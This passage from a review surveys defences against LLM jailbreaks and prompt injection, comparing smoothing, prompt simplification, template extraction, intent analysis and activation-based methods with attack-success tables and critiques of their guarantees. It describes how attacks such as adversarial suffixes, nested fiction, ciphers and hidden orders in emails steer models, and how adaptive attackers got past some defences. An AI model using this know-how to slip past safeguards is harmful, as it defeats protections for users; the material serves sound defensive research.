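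Lin and colleagues argue that the repair rarely undoes the disturbance, because the disturbance affects scattered words while the rewriter works from the overall meaning and rewords the whole prompt. The repair also adds changes, so the first step needs less noise. Their argument is plausible for a suffix, but a wrapper is part of the overall meaning, so a good repair could restore it.

The main tests included AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. These are the results on Vicuna-7B, with policy networks for both methods that use rewrites:

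| Defence | Suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The new method is much safer than SmoothLLM and nearly doubles the share of instructions followed. Its gains over SemanticSmooth are smaller, which suggests that rewriting provides most of the protection against fluent attacks. The difference was larger on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's ASR was 24% with SemanticSmooth and 12% with the new method. Removing the repair step raised the ASR on Vicuna from 0% to 7.2%, but the researchers reported this only for suffix attacks.

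Lin and colleagues also compared the operations one by one. Changing characters worked better against suffix attacks, with an ASR of 3–10% compared with 17–26% for changing words. Against PAIR, changing words worked better, with an ASR of 50–60% compared with 72–78% for changing characters. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so the method picks between the two types of change at random.

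### What "guaranteed" means

The guarantee in the title is a theorem about the vote. Suppose that each copy independently gets a refusal with probability $p$. Then the vote refuses with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N} \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

A 95% guarantee ($\epsilon = 0.05$) requires $p$ to be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.96 with seven. With two copies, the required probability is above 1, so the formula gives no guarantee, even though a two-copy version of the method kept the ASR of suffix attacks on Llama 2 at 1% or less. The bound is quite loose for so few copies, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. The exact sum given earlier shows that ten copies reach 95% once $p$ is about 0.70.

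The theorem takes $p$ as given. To connect it to the amount of disturbance $q$, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to $q$, at a rate $L$ that they call a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant normally sets a maximum rate of change, but this argument requires a minimum, which is a stronger claim about the model that the paper doesn't prove. The PAIR results show that the effect can be weak, since at least 72% of the attacks still succeeded after the vote with ten copies and 10% of characters changed.

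SmoothLLM's earlier certificate does derive $p$, but only for suffixes. It assumes that a suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Then $p$ is the probability that at least $k$ of the random changes land in the suffix. Robey and colleagues' attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix, so a suffix with $k = 5$ would fail in nearly every copy.

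In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested that assumption and found that the ASR declines gradually as more characters change, without dropping to zero at any particular $k$. They replaced the assumption with a weaker condition that after at least $k$ changes, the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For suffixes on Llama 2, swapping six characters brought the fitted ASR down to 5%, and ten copies would then typically give a 95% guarantee. These values come from measurements of one attack on one model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would need a larger $k$, and that their independence assumption may fail for attacks that exploit the structure of language.

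None of these theorems limits how low $p$ can be for an attack that nobody has measured, and the defender can't learn much about $p$ from a single vote. With the standard confidence interval that Pratap and colleagues use, the defender needs at least six copies, all with the same verdict, to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is above one half. An attacker only needs a prompt that still works in most of its rewrites, because $p$ is then below one half and adding copies makes the wrong verdict more likely. The 38% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that got past Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing on Vicuna were probably mostly prompts of this kind.

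## Simplifying a prompt to its plain request

A faithful paraphrase of the detective prompt still has a detective in it, whereas a *simplification* drops the role, the story and the stated purpose and keeps only the question about malware. If a wrapper consists of some text $w_1$ before the plain request and some text $w_2$ after it, the rewriter should return the request alone:

$$R(w_1 \,\Vert\, S_0 \,\Vert\, w_2) \approx S_0$$

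A faithful paraphrase would restate all three parts in new words, leaving a semantic attack intact. Simplification has a chance against such attacks because it drops two of the parts.

The rewriter must keep the aim even when the aim is harmful. Some other rewriting systems do the opposite. The "Safety Rewriter" in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) is told to remove or neutralise any risky intent and steer the prompt towards something lawful and educational. *SHARD* (2026) tells its rewriter to assume that the user means well and to change only the wording that could cause harm. Rewriters like these might turn the malware question into one about how companies protect their computers. The target model could answer that safely, but it would be answering a different question, and the defence would depend on the rewriter detecting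 the harm. A simplifier only has to state the request plainly enough for another model to judge it.

### When the stated purpose may be real

The main difficulty, as the detective prompt shows, is that a stated purpose may be genuine. In *Context Misleads LLMs*, Kim and Harris (2025) give the example of a question about making explosive materials, which looks malicious on its own but may be ordinary in a chemistry class. They remove such context anyway because a user can invent it. Under this policy, nothing users say about their purpose can make a request more acceptable. This is easy to defend for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, but harder for the malware question, which can have an innocent purpose.

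Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, prove a simple limit that applies here. Let $f$ be a procedure that reduces a prompt $Q$ to a shorter representation, and let $\phi(Q)$ be some property of the prompt that matters for safety. If two prompts have

$$f(Q_1) = f(Q_2) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(Q_1) \neq \phi(Q_2)$$

then no later step that sees only the representation can recover the property for both. Suppose one user supplies details that make an investigation credible and another supplies a thin cover story. If a simplifier reduces both prompts to the bare malware question, every later component must treat the two users alike. A defence can avoid this only by keeping the original prompt and looking at it again.

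Yin and colleagues also object to recovering intent directly, because this kind of attack manipulates how a model interprets the prompt, and a model has to interpret the same prompt to extract the intent. The objection is serious, but extracting a request is a different task from answering it. A model that would play along with a story may still be able to report the request it contains.

### Separating the template from the question

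Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, start from the observation that many jailbreaks consist of a reusable template with a harmful question inserted in it. Their defence keeps a database of known templates and handles each prompt in three steps:

1. Find the stored template that most resembles the prompt.
2. Put an unrelated harmful question into that template, to make a worked example in which the template and the question are already separated.
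3. Show the example to the target model and instruct it to separate the user's prompt in the same way, state the question, and then respond.

A second version uses one model to extract the question and another to respond to it. The tests used automated attacks, encodings and templates collected from the web. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the six target models.

| Target model | Paraphrase by GPT | RePD, one model | RePD, two models |
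|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 26% | 6% |
| Vicuna 33B | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 4% | 1% |

Both versions did better than paraphrasing, and the two-model version did much better than the one-model version. A single model still has the whole wrapper in front of it when it answers, even though it has just identified the wrapper as a template, while the answering model in the two-model version works from the extracted question. The difference suggests that removing a wrapper protects a model better than pointing it out. Some of the gain may come from having a second model that can refuse, as was also possible with paraphrasing.

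The database helps but isn't essential. In a separate comparison on Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 34% when the model received only the instruction to find the real question, and 12% when it also saw a worked example. The ASR stayed below 15% for attacks whose templates were missing from the database.

Wang, Liu and Xiao also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. When the defence's instructions had fixed wording, these attackers succeeded 76% of the time against Vicuna 7B and 54% of the time against Llama 2 7B. Replacing words in the instructions with random synonyms for each prompt reduced these rates to 6% and 11%. The 6% is lower than the 26% in the main test, even though knowing the defence shouldn't make an attacker less successful. The most likely explanation is that the changing words disrupted the automated searches that produced the attacks. A prompt written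 by a person to mislead the extraction step through its meaning wouldn't depend on the exact words of the instructions.

### Training a model to extract the request

Kim and Harris trained a model specifically for extraction, which they call *Context Filtering*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 800 examples. In 400 of these, random tokens interrupt a harmful question, and the correct output is the question without them. Another 200 place harmful questions inside ten handwritten jailbreak templates. The last 200 are ordinary prompts that the model should return unchanged. They are included because a model trained only to extract would start cutting parts out of every prompt.

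The model writes a short explanation of what the prompt is doing, called an "internal thought", followed by the extracted request. The target model receives only the request. Kim and Harris tested this with 50 prompts for each of six attacks. The next table shows the ASR on Vicuna 7B, with a final column for a version of the filter trained without the explanations.

| Attack | No defence | Context Filtering | Without explanations |
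|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 98% | 10% | 28% |
| AutoDAN (evolved role prompts) | 88% | 4% | 10% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 56% | 10% | 32% |
| PAIR (prompts revised by a model) | 88% | 24% | 70% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 100% | 14% | 87% |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in another task) | 100% | 42% | 96% |

The explanations made little difference against AutoDAN but a very large one against the last three attacks. Apparently, the model needs a description of a wrapper that surrounds the request with a plausible task before it can reliably set that wrapper aside. This counts against treating simplification as a kind of text compression, since the model has to identify the purpose of each part of the prompt.

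In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. When ShieldLM, a safety classifier, classified the replies, the ASR against undefended Vicuna was higher for AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer but lower for the other four attacks. For ReNeLLM it was only 26%, and the filter reduced this to 10%. By either measure, the filter stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

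Some of the remaining failures happened after a correct extraction. In one case the filter reduced a nested prompt to a blunt request for a tutorial video on fraud, and Vicuna answered it. Kim and Harris found that Vicuna complied with 4% of plain harmful requests, compared with none for Llama 2 and ChatGPT. The third premise failed here, as it did for Alpaca in the paraphrase tests. But 4% is too low to account for most of the 42% against ReNeLLM, so the extraction probably failed often too. The filter was built for single messages in English, and Kim and Harris did not extend it to encoded prompts or requests spread over several turns.

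### SRD-GUARD: comparing a prompt with its simplified forms

Both of these defences extract one request and rely on the target model to refuse it. SRD-GUARD, by Wang, Wan and Wang, extracts several requests, scores their risk, and compares them with the original prompt. Using several requests gives some protection against a single bad extraction, and the comparison lets the original prompt, including any real purpose it contains, still affect the decision.

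The process has four steps:

1. A rewriter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its reasoning mode, produces five simplified versions of the prompt. Its instructions are to state what the user ultimately wants as directly as possible. They don't list any kinds of context to delete.

2. Four small language models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B) each give the original and the five rewrites a risk score from 0 to 10. That makes 24 scores for every prompt.

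3. The system averages the scores. With $s_{i,j}$ as the score that scorer $j$ gives to text $i$, and with the original prompt as text 0, each text gets the joint score

$$S_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_{i,j}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, 5$$

   In this notation $S_0$ is the risk score of the original prompt, not the plain request of the earlier sections. The average risk of the rewrites, and its difference from the risk of the original, are

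$$S_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S_i, \qquad \Delta = S_{\text{var}} - S_0$$

4. The system chooses one of four outcomes:

| Scores | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The original or any rewrite scores 6.0 or more | Block the prompt |
| The original and all the rewrites score below 3.0 | Pass on the original unchanged |
| Anything else, with $\Delta > 0$ | Pass on the highest-risk rewrite with a warning |
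| Anything else, with $\Delta \le 0$ | Pass on the original with a warning |

In an example with invented scores, a prompt gets $S_0 = 4.0$, and its five rewrites get 5.0, 5.5, 4.5, 5.2 and 4.8. No score reaches 6.0, so the system doesn't block the prompt, but the scores are too high for it to pass unchanged. The rewrites average $S_{\text{var}} = 5.0$, so $\Delta = 1.0$. The prompt looks riskier when simplified, which suggests that the context was hiding some of the risk. The target model therefore receives the rewrite that scored 5.5, along with a warning. If that rewrite had scored 6.0, the system would have blocked the prompt.

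The defence sends the target model the rewrite with the highest risk score because the harm is easiest to see in that version. A lower score may only mean that a rewrite has kept more of the disguise or put the request more mildly, and either would make the target model more likely to comply. Wang, Wan and Wang report that target models were more likely to recognise and reject harmful requests in the highest-scoring form. If the request is legitimate, the target model can still answer it.

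A single rewrite is enough to trigger the blocking rule, unlike the majority votes in the previous section. If each of five rewrites independently has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful request, a majority will expose it 50% of the time, but at least one will expose it 97% of the time. The rule also lets a single misleading rewrite block a legitimate prompt.

The rule for the middle range is more fragile because it depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. If the rewrites averaged 4.05 and the original scored 4.0, the target model would receive a rewrite instead of the user's own words, although a difference of 0.05 on a ten-point scale is probably noise.

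### Results and the effect of removing the rewrites

Wang, Wan and Wang took 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and disguised each one with three attacks. UniAttack is an automated method that hides the request in context, DeepInception uses nested fiction, and the third attack puts the request into a cipher. The target models were a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had tuned not to refuse and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has ordinary safety training. The table gives the defence success rate (DSR).

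| Attack | Llama, full system | Llama, no rewrites | DeepSeek, full system | DeepSeek, no rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAttack | 91.00% | 41.58% | 100% | 49.01% |
| DeepInception | 98.33% | 47.03% | 100% | 90.59% |
| Cipher | 85.00% | 63.37% | 100% | 53.96% |
| Average | 91.44% | 50.66% | 100% | 64.52% |

Removing the rewrites lowered DSR by 41 percentage points on Llama and 35 on DeepSeek. The paper's margins of error are consistent with about 200 trials per attack for these reduced versions, so chance can't explain drops of this size. On DeepSeek, scorers that saw only the original prompt added very little. DSR ranged from 47.5% to about 85% across the three attacks with no defence, and from 49% to 91% with scoring alone. This is the clearest evidence so far that simplification can expose requests that models miss in their original form. The cipher results also show that the first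 premise can hold for some encodings, presumably because a strong rewriter can decode text that the small scorers can't read.

The two target models depend on different parts of the system. The uncensored Llama rarely refuses, so nearly all its protection has to come from blocking. Wang, Wan and Wang say that SRD-GUARD identified almost 93% of the attacks as risky but deliberately left some of them in the middle range, to avoid rejecting too many legitimate prompts. A model like Llama will often answer those, whereas DeepSeek refused them all, so its score was perfect. The warnings and the high-risk rewrites therefore depend on the third premise, while the blocking rule relies on the scorers' judgement instead.

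The other components mattered less for stopping attacks. With a single scorer instead of four, the average DSR was about 90% on Llama and 96% on DeepSeek, so the main benefit of four scorers is that they wrongly refuse far fewer legitimate prompts. Without the decision rules, it was about 79% on both models. On average, SRD-GUARD also beat the three prompt-based defences it was compared with, although Intention Analysis, which first asks a model to identify the user's intent, did better against UniAttack on Llama.

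### How far to trust the SRD-GUARD figures

All three attacks were static. Nobody tried to write prompts whose simplified forms would score below 6.0, as an attacker who knew the system would. DeepInception and the cipher attack date from 2023. UniAttack is recent, but the three people who wrote SRD-GUARD also worked on it, so they knew that attack unusually well when they designed the defence.

The researchers also compared possible settings on the cipher attack with the uncensored Llama, which is one of the six combinations in the headline results. The 85% in the table is the best figure from that comparison. Choosing the settings on a test and then reporting the same test tends to flatter a system, and here the choice mattered a great deal:

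| Number of scorers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSR, cipher attack on Llama | 75% | 71% | 74% | 85% | 66% |

Adding a fifth scorer, Phi-3 Mini, reduced the DSR by 19 points. Since the system uses a plain average with a fixed threshold, one lenient scorer can pull the average below the threshold even when the others score the prompt above it. For example, four scores averaging 6.5 would block a prompt, but a fifth score of 3.0 would lower the average to 5.8 and put the prompt in the middle range. The thresholds of 3.0 and 6.0 therefore suit these four models together and may not work for other combinations. Wang, Wan and Wang suggest that better scorers could be swapped in as they appear, but doing so would require setting the thresholds again.

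The number of rewrites made less difference. The DSR was 80% with one, 81% with three, 85% with five and 82% with seven. If each rewrite had been an independent chance to expose the request, five should have left almost no failures. As with the votes over rewritten prompts, the rewrites of one prompt seem to succeed or fail together. The system also has to run four scoring models on six texts before the target model receives anything, so the extra rewrites add a lot of computation for a small gain.

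### Removing the tone

Panda and Rai (2025) found in *Say It Differently* that tone alone can act as a wrapper, making models more likely to comply with a harmful request. Their defence, *style neutralisation*, is a light form of simplification. GPT-4.1 rewrites each prompt in a neutral style with the same meaning, and the target model sees only the rewrite.

They tested it on 16 models with requests from three collections. This table covers four of the models and two of the collections, HarmBench and JailbreakHub. It shows the ASR for the original requests, the versions that GPT-4.1 reworded in eleven styles, and the neutralised versions.

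| Target model | HarmBench: original | Styled | Neutralised | JailbreakHub: original | Styled | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% | 59.6% | 73.1% | 14.6% |
| Command R+ | 25.5% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 28.0% | 11.5% | 10.3% | 30.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 28.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 1.9% |

On HarmBench, the first three models' attack success rates after simplification were close to their rates for the plain requests. The theory of simplification predicts this result, because the rewriter removes what the attacker added.

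On JailbreakHub, neutralising brought the ASR far below the rate for the original requests. Removing an added style can't do that, so the rewriter must have changed something else too, perhaps by dropping wrappers already in the prompts, softening the requests or declining to rewrite some of them. Panda and Rai argue that the falls in ASR are causal evidence for the effect of style rather than incidental effects of rewording. The natural control would have been an ordinary paraphrase by GPT-4.1, and without one the JailbreakHub results don't support that claim.

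Two features of the test probably make the defence look more effective than it is. GPT-4.1 wrote the styled versions, neutralised them and judged the answers, so it was partly undoing its own work. Also, no single style averaged more than 14% on HarmBench, so the styled figures appear to count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions worked. If the neutralised figures allow only one attempt per request, some of the improvement comes from giving the attacker fewer tries. Panda and Rai acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

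### Turning commands into descriptions

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting against prompt injection, in which the attack comes from a document rather than the user. It protects *agents*, models that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or moving money. Its rewriter changes the text so that it no longer reads as an instruction but keeps the information, without trying to identify the text's purpose.

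The rewriting can have three stages. The first turns structured data that looks like a tool command into ordinary sentences. The second puts instructions into the third person, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the document, someone should send it. The third weakens justifications, so a payment described as required becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only as a check. The agent reads the original documents and proposes an action. The system then runs the agent again with the same history of actions but with the rewritten documents. If the agent proposes an equivalent action, the system allows the original one. If not, the system infers that the original action came from the documents rather than the user's request, and blocks it. For example, an agent asked to summarise some emails should still propose a summary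 after the rewrite removes their commanding tone. It should no longer propose forwarding them if only a hidden order in the emails called for that.

Two stages of rewriting were enough in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the ASR was 12.17% after the first stage alone and 0% once the second, third-person stage was added, so the default settings leave out the third stage. The default settings also keep the rewritten text out of the agent's real work. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.59% of its tasks under these settings, compared with 61.76% when it had to act on the rewritten documents.

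AttriGuard has faced a harder test than the simplification defences above. He et al. gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, information about which actions it had blocked, and up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.56% of the cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 9.84% with Llama 3.3 70B. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and delete injected instructions, had stopped every static attack in the same cases, but it failed against this attacker in 29.51% and 40.98% of them, respectively. The comparison supports weakening all instructions over trying to recognise the malicious ones, though AttriGuard's check on actions also contributed to its results.

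The method is harder to apply to jailbreaks. With an injection, the system can compare the agent's actions with the user's trusted request, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so there is no separate trusted request. Rewriting the malware question as "the user asks how to install malware" makes it less of a command, but the model still has to decide whether to answer.

### Treating a failed simplification as a warning

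Yin and colleagues' DoubtProbe checks what is lost when a prompt is simplified, so it doesn't have to trust the simplified version. It reduces the prompt to a structured outline, reconstructs the prompt from the outline alone, and compares the result with the original. Some attacks scatter the parts of a request through program code or a chain of symbols, which the target model has to put together. If the outline misses some of these parts, the reconstruction will too, and DoubtProbe treats the mismatch as a sign of an attack. A second branch checks directly whether the original prompt is harmful.

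With Qwen2.5-72B running the defence, the ASR fell from 15.2% to 0.1% on CodeAttack, a set of prompts that hide requests in code-like structures. On JBB, a more general jailbreak benchmark, it fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. The difference makes sense because a fluent story can be reduced to an outline and rebuilt with nothing missing. The comparison then doesn't flag it, so the defence depends on the second branch detecting the harm in the original prompt. The detective prompt would be an example, since an outline with an investigator, a fraud and a question about malware would preserve everything in it.

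## Asking a model to name the user's intent

Simplification replaces the prompt, so the target model never receives the part about the detective. A defence that names the intent usually leaves that part in. A model first states what the user wants, and that statement then guides the answer or refusal. If $I$ is the stated intent, the target model produces $M(S, I)$ from the original prompt $S$ and $I$, whereas a rewriting defence gives it only $R(S)$.

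Keeping the prompt lets the model use a genuine investigator's details when it decides. But the wrapper also stays, which was the weakness of the one-model version of RePD.

### Intention Analysis

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, proposed a method that needs no training and no second model. It has two steps:

1. The system puts an instruction in front of the user's prompt. It tells the target model to identify the essential intention, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer yet. The reply must open with a fixed phrase.
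2. In the same conversation, the system tells the model to answer the original prompt with that intention in mind, while keeping to its own safety rules.

With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the two instructions, the stated intent and the final reply are

$$I = M(u_1 \,\Vert\, S), \qquad \text{reply} = M(u_1 \,\Vert\, S,\; I,\; u_2)$$

The researchers tested eight models against adversarial suffixes, nested fiction and two collections of elaborate jailbreaks. They also tested most of the models against AutoDAN's role prompts. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for five of the models. It includes two simpler defences: asking the model whether the prompt is harmful, and Self-Reminder, which adds a general reminder to behave responsibly.

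| Target model | No defence | Asked if harmful | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 34.0% | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 48.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 42.8% | 49.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The ASR fell by an average of 48 percentage points across all eight models. On the two Vicuna models, a direct question about harm and a reminder each reduced the ASR far less than the intent step did. On better-trained models, the reminder alone produced most of the reduction, so the intent step added little.

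The scoring probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. For most of the attacks, a reply counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal" and "unethical", and an instruction to think about legality makes those words more likely. But the word list can't explain all of the improvement, because the ASR on Vicuna-7B also fell from 48% to 3% on a jailbreak collection where GPT-3.5 judged the replies instead.

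A faster *one-pass* version uses a single instruction to tell the model to identify the intention, consider whether it breaks the rules, and then respond. On one jailbreak collection, it did as well as the two-pass version on Vicuna-13B, with an ASR of 1.1%. On Vicuna-7B, the ASR was 5.5% with one pass and 0.3% with two. One pass helped ChatGLM-6B little, reducing the ASR from 45.8% to 39.0%, while two passes reduced it to 6.1%. One pass took an average of 12.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 19.5 for two.

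The one-pass instruction also lets the model skip explaining the intention, so the model may never write it down. Weaker models may need to write it down, or they may just need a separate turn in which they can't yet answer.

### Whether the stated intention matters

Zhang and colleagues report that several models recognised the intention behind nearly every jailbreak, but they counted any reply that opened with the required phrase as a success. They say that these replies went on to identify the intention, but they give no separate measure of accuracy. A reply could open correctly and still misidentify the intention, for example by saying that the user wants to solve a fraud case.

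Even with every stated intention replaced by a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, the ASR on one collection stayed below 10%. Correct intentions gave better results, but much of the protection evidently came from something else.

The researchers credit the two-turn conversation format. It may help because the last text the model reads before answering is the defender's instruction rather than the attacker's. In their measurements, Vicuna-13B's attention to the jailbreak prompt was much lower in both steps than without the defence, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, Intention Analysis works partly as a well-placed safety reminder, and its low ASR is weaker evidence for recovering the plain request than it first appears.

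Recognising the intention also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B both followed the first instruction almost every time on the same collection, but Vicuna then gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the prompts and MPT to 19%. This method depends as much as simplification does on the third premise, that the target model refuses the plain request.

### Describing the disguise first

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Essence-Driven Defense Framework* (EDDF), which gives the model more help in finding the real question. EDDF starts with a collection of known jailbreaks. A language model lists the techniques each jailbreak uses, such as an invented persona or a claim to be doing research, and combines them into a short summary called the *attack essence*. This summary describes how the request is disguised rather than the harmful request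 itself. A further check rejects summaries that misdescribe the attack or go into its harmful details.

The system then handles each new prompt in three steps:

1. A model summarises the techniques in the prompt in the same way.
2. The system compares this summary with the stored ones by meaning, and retrieves up to five jailbreaks whose summaries are similar enough. If none are, a model classifies the prompt without examples.
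3. A model reads the prompt, its summary and the retrieved jailbreaks. It works out the question that the user actually wants answered, decoding it if necessary, and judges whether that question is harmful regardless of its framing.

For the detective prompt, the summary might include an investigator's role and a stated professional purpose. The retrieved examples would show how other jailbreaks use such roles, and the final step should identify the question about malware. RePD uses a similar database but matches the text of templates, while EDDF matches descriptions that can stay the same when the wording changes.

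The researchers tested this with Qwen-Plus as the target model. They used both the attacks in the store and new versions that they had translated, encoded or placed in other stories.

| Defence | Stored attacks | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Intention Analysis | 12.6% | 25.4% |
| Self-Reminder | 16.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.0% | 42.4% |

EDDF rejected 2.2% of the legitimate prompts, some of which the researchers had disguised as jailbreaks; Intention Analysis rejected far more.

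The final judgement mattered most. When the system instead blocked any prompt that closely resembled a stored attack, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 35% and the share of legitimate prompts rejected rose to 36%. Harmless requests can be disguised in the same ways as harmful ones, so the system has to examine the underlying question. The summaries also helped. When the system matched the raw text of prompts instead, the ASR was 22%.

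These results show that EDDF can handle new versions of familiar techniques, but not that it can handle new techniques. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't defend against attacks missing from its store. The reported results also came from the best of the settings compared. Retrieving three, seven or ten examples instead of five raised the ASR to between 9% and 10%, and other similarity thresholds raised it to between 10% and 12%.

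The method also needs a capable model. The ASR was 26% with Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as for Intention Analysis on Qwen-Plus. It was barely lower, at 25%, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason.

### Finding the intent without asking for it

Intention Analysis and EDDF both ask a language model to read the attacker's text and report on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reactivating Alignment* with a system called SENTINEL. They observe that a model's answer tends to reflect the prompt's real request, however elaborately disguised, so the parts of the prompt that match the answer in meaning should reveal the intent.

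SENTINEL runs while the target model is writing, once every ten tokens for up to ten checks. It divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and represents each window by the average of the model's internal activity over it. It then gives every window a weight by solving

$$\min_{p,\,q}\; p^\top D_{xy}\, q \;-\; \alpha\left(p^\top D_{xx}\, p + q^\top D_{yy}\, q\right)$$

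Here $p$ and $q$ are the weights of the prompt's windows and the answer's windows, and each set adds up to 1. $D_{xy}$ contains the distances in meaning between the prompt's windows and the answer's, while $D_{xx}$ and $D_{yy}$ contain the distances within each text. The first term is small when the weight falls on parts of the prompt and the answer that mean similar things. The subtracted terms favour variety within each text, because without them all the weight could go to a single closely matching pair of windows and the context would be lost. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.25.

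If the target model has begun to explain how malware gets onto a computer, the question about malware should get a high weight and the detective's circumstances a low one. SENTINEL drops low-weight tokens at five levels of strictness and keeps the two resulting texts that differ most. It then measures how strongly each activates the model's internal refusal signal. If their average is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, SENTINEL stops the answer and refuses.

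The first section described evidence that some jailbreaks suppress this refusal signal. Chen and colleagues found that the signal was much stronger for the extracted text than for the full jailbreak. They compared SENTINEL with both forms of Intention Analysis on two newer models, using 300 test cases per attack in their main set-up. This table gives the ASR.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: one-pass | Two-pass | SENTINEL | Qwen 2.5 14B: one-pass | Two-pass | SENTINEL |
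|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 4.7% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| PAIR | 19.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 20.3% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN | 18.3% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 0.7% |
| Mixed intents | 12.7% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Two-pass Intention Analysis was slightly better than SENTINEL against suffixes. SENTINEL was much better against AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, which surround the request with long roles and templates. SENTINEL's weakest results were for prompts that mix a harmful request with harmless ones, where part of the answer may match the harmless requests.

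Chen and colleagues also found that a prompt can override the instruction to analyse its intent, so that the model starts carrying out the request in the step meant only to describe it. In such cases the second premise, that the attack does not steer the rewriter, fails. A system using two passes should therefore never show the user the output of the first.

Matching removes that instruction, but an attacker can still try to mislead the matching. The researchers tested an attacker with full access to the model who tried to make irrelevant words score higher than the words that revealed the intent. When this worked, the answers often drifted off the subject, and forcing them to stay on it made the intent visible again. The attack success rate was between 3% and 7% in all six versions of the test.

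SENTINEL needs access to the target model's internal activity, so only someone who runs the model can use it, whereas Intention Analysis works through an ordinary chat interface. SENTINEL also needs the target model to begin an answer, which a system would have to hold back until the checks had passed.

### Do reasoning models already do this?

A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of thought before its answer, where it can work out what the user wants. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described how the company trained its o-series models to use the chain of thought for safety. The models learned the text of OpenAI's safety policies and how to reflect on a prompt, identify the relevant policy and draft a response that follows it. BlueDot Impact's explanation of the method for newcomers reproduces OpenAI's example of a jailbreak with an encoded request. A target model that decoded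 such a request in its chain of thought and judged the result would be doing intent recognition itself.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a common version of this training in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* to pass safety reasoning from strong models to weaker ones. A strong reasoning model receives each training prompt with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and a response. A scoring model filters the results. The weaker model then trains on the prompt, reasoning and response without seeing the policy. Reinforcement learning often follows.

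The weaker models, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to reason in this style but kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. They were also inconsistent, and many harmful prompts that they answered unsafely on one attempt got safe responses on more than half of eight attempts. When the researchers picked the response whose internal representation was least like the original model's, the ASR fell by about 28–35% of its previous value, depending on the benchmark.

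The written reasoning may not affect the decision at all. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted with 76–88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, where guessing would give 50%.

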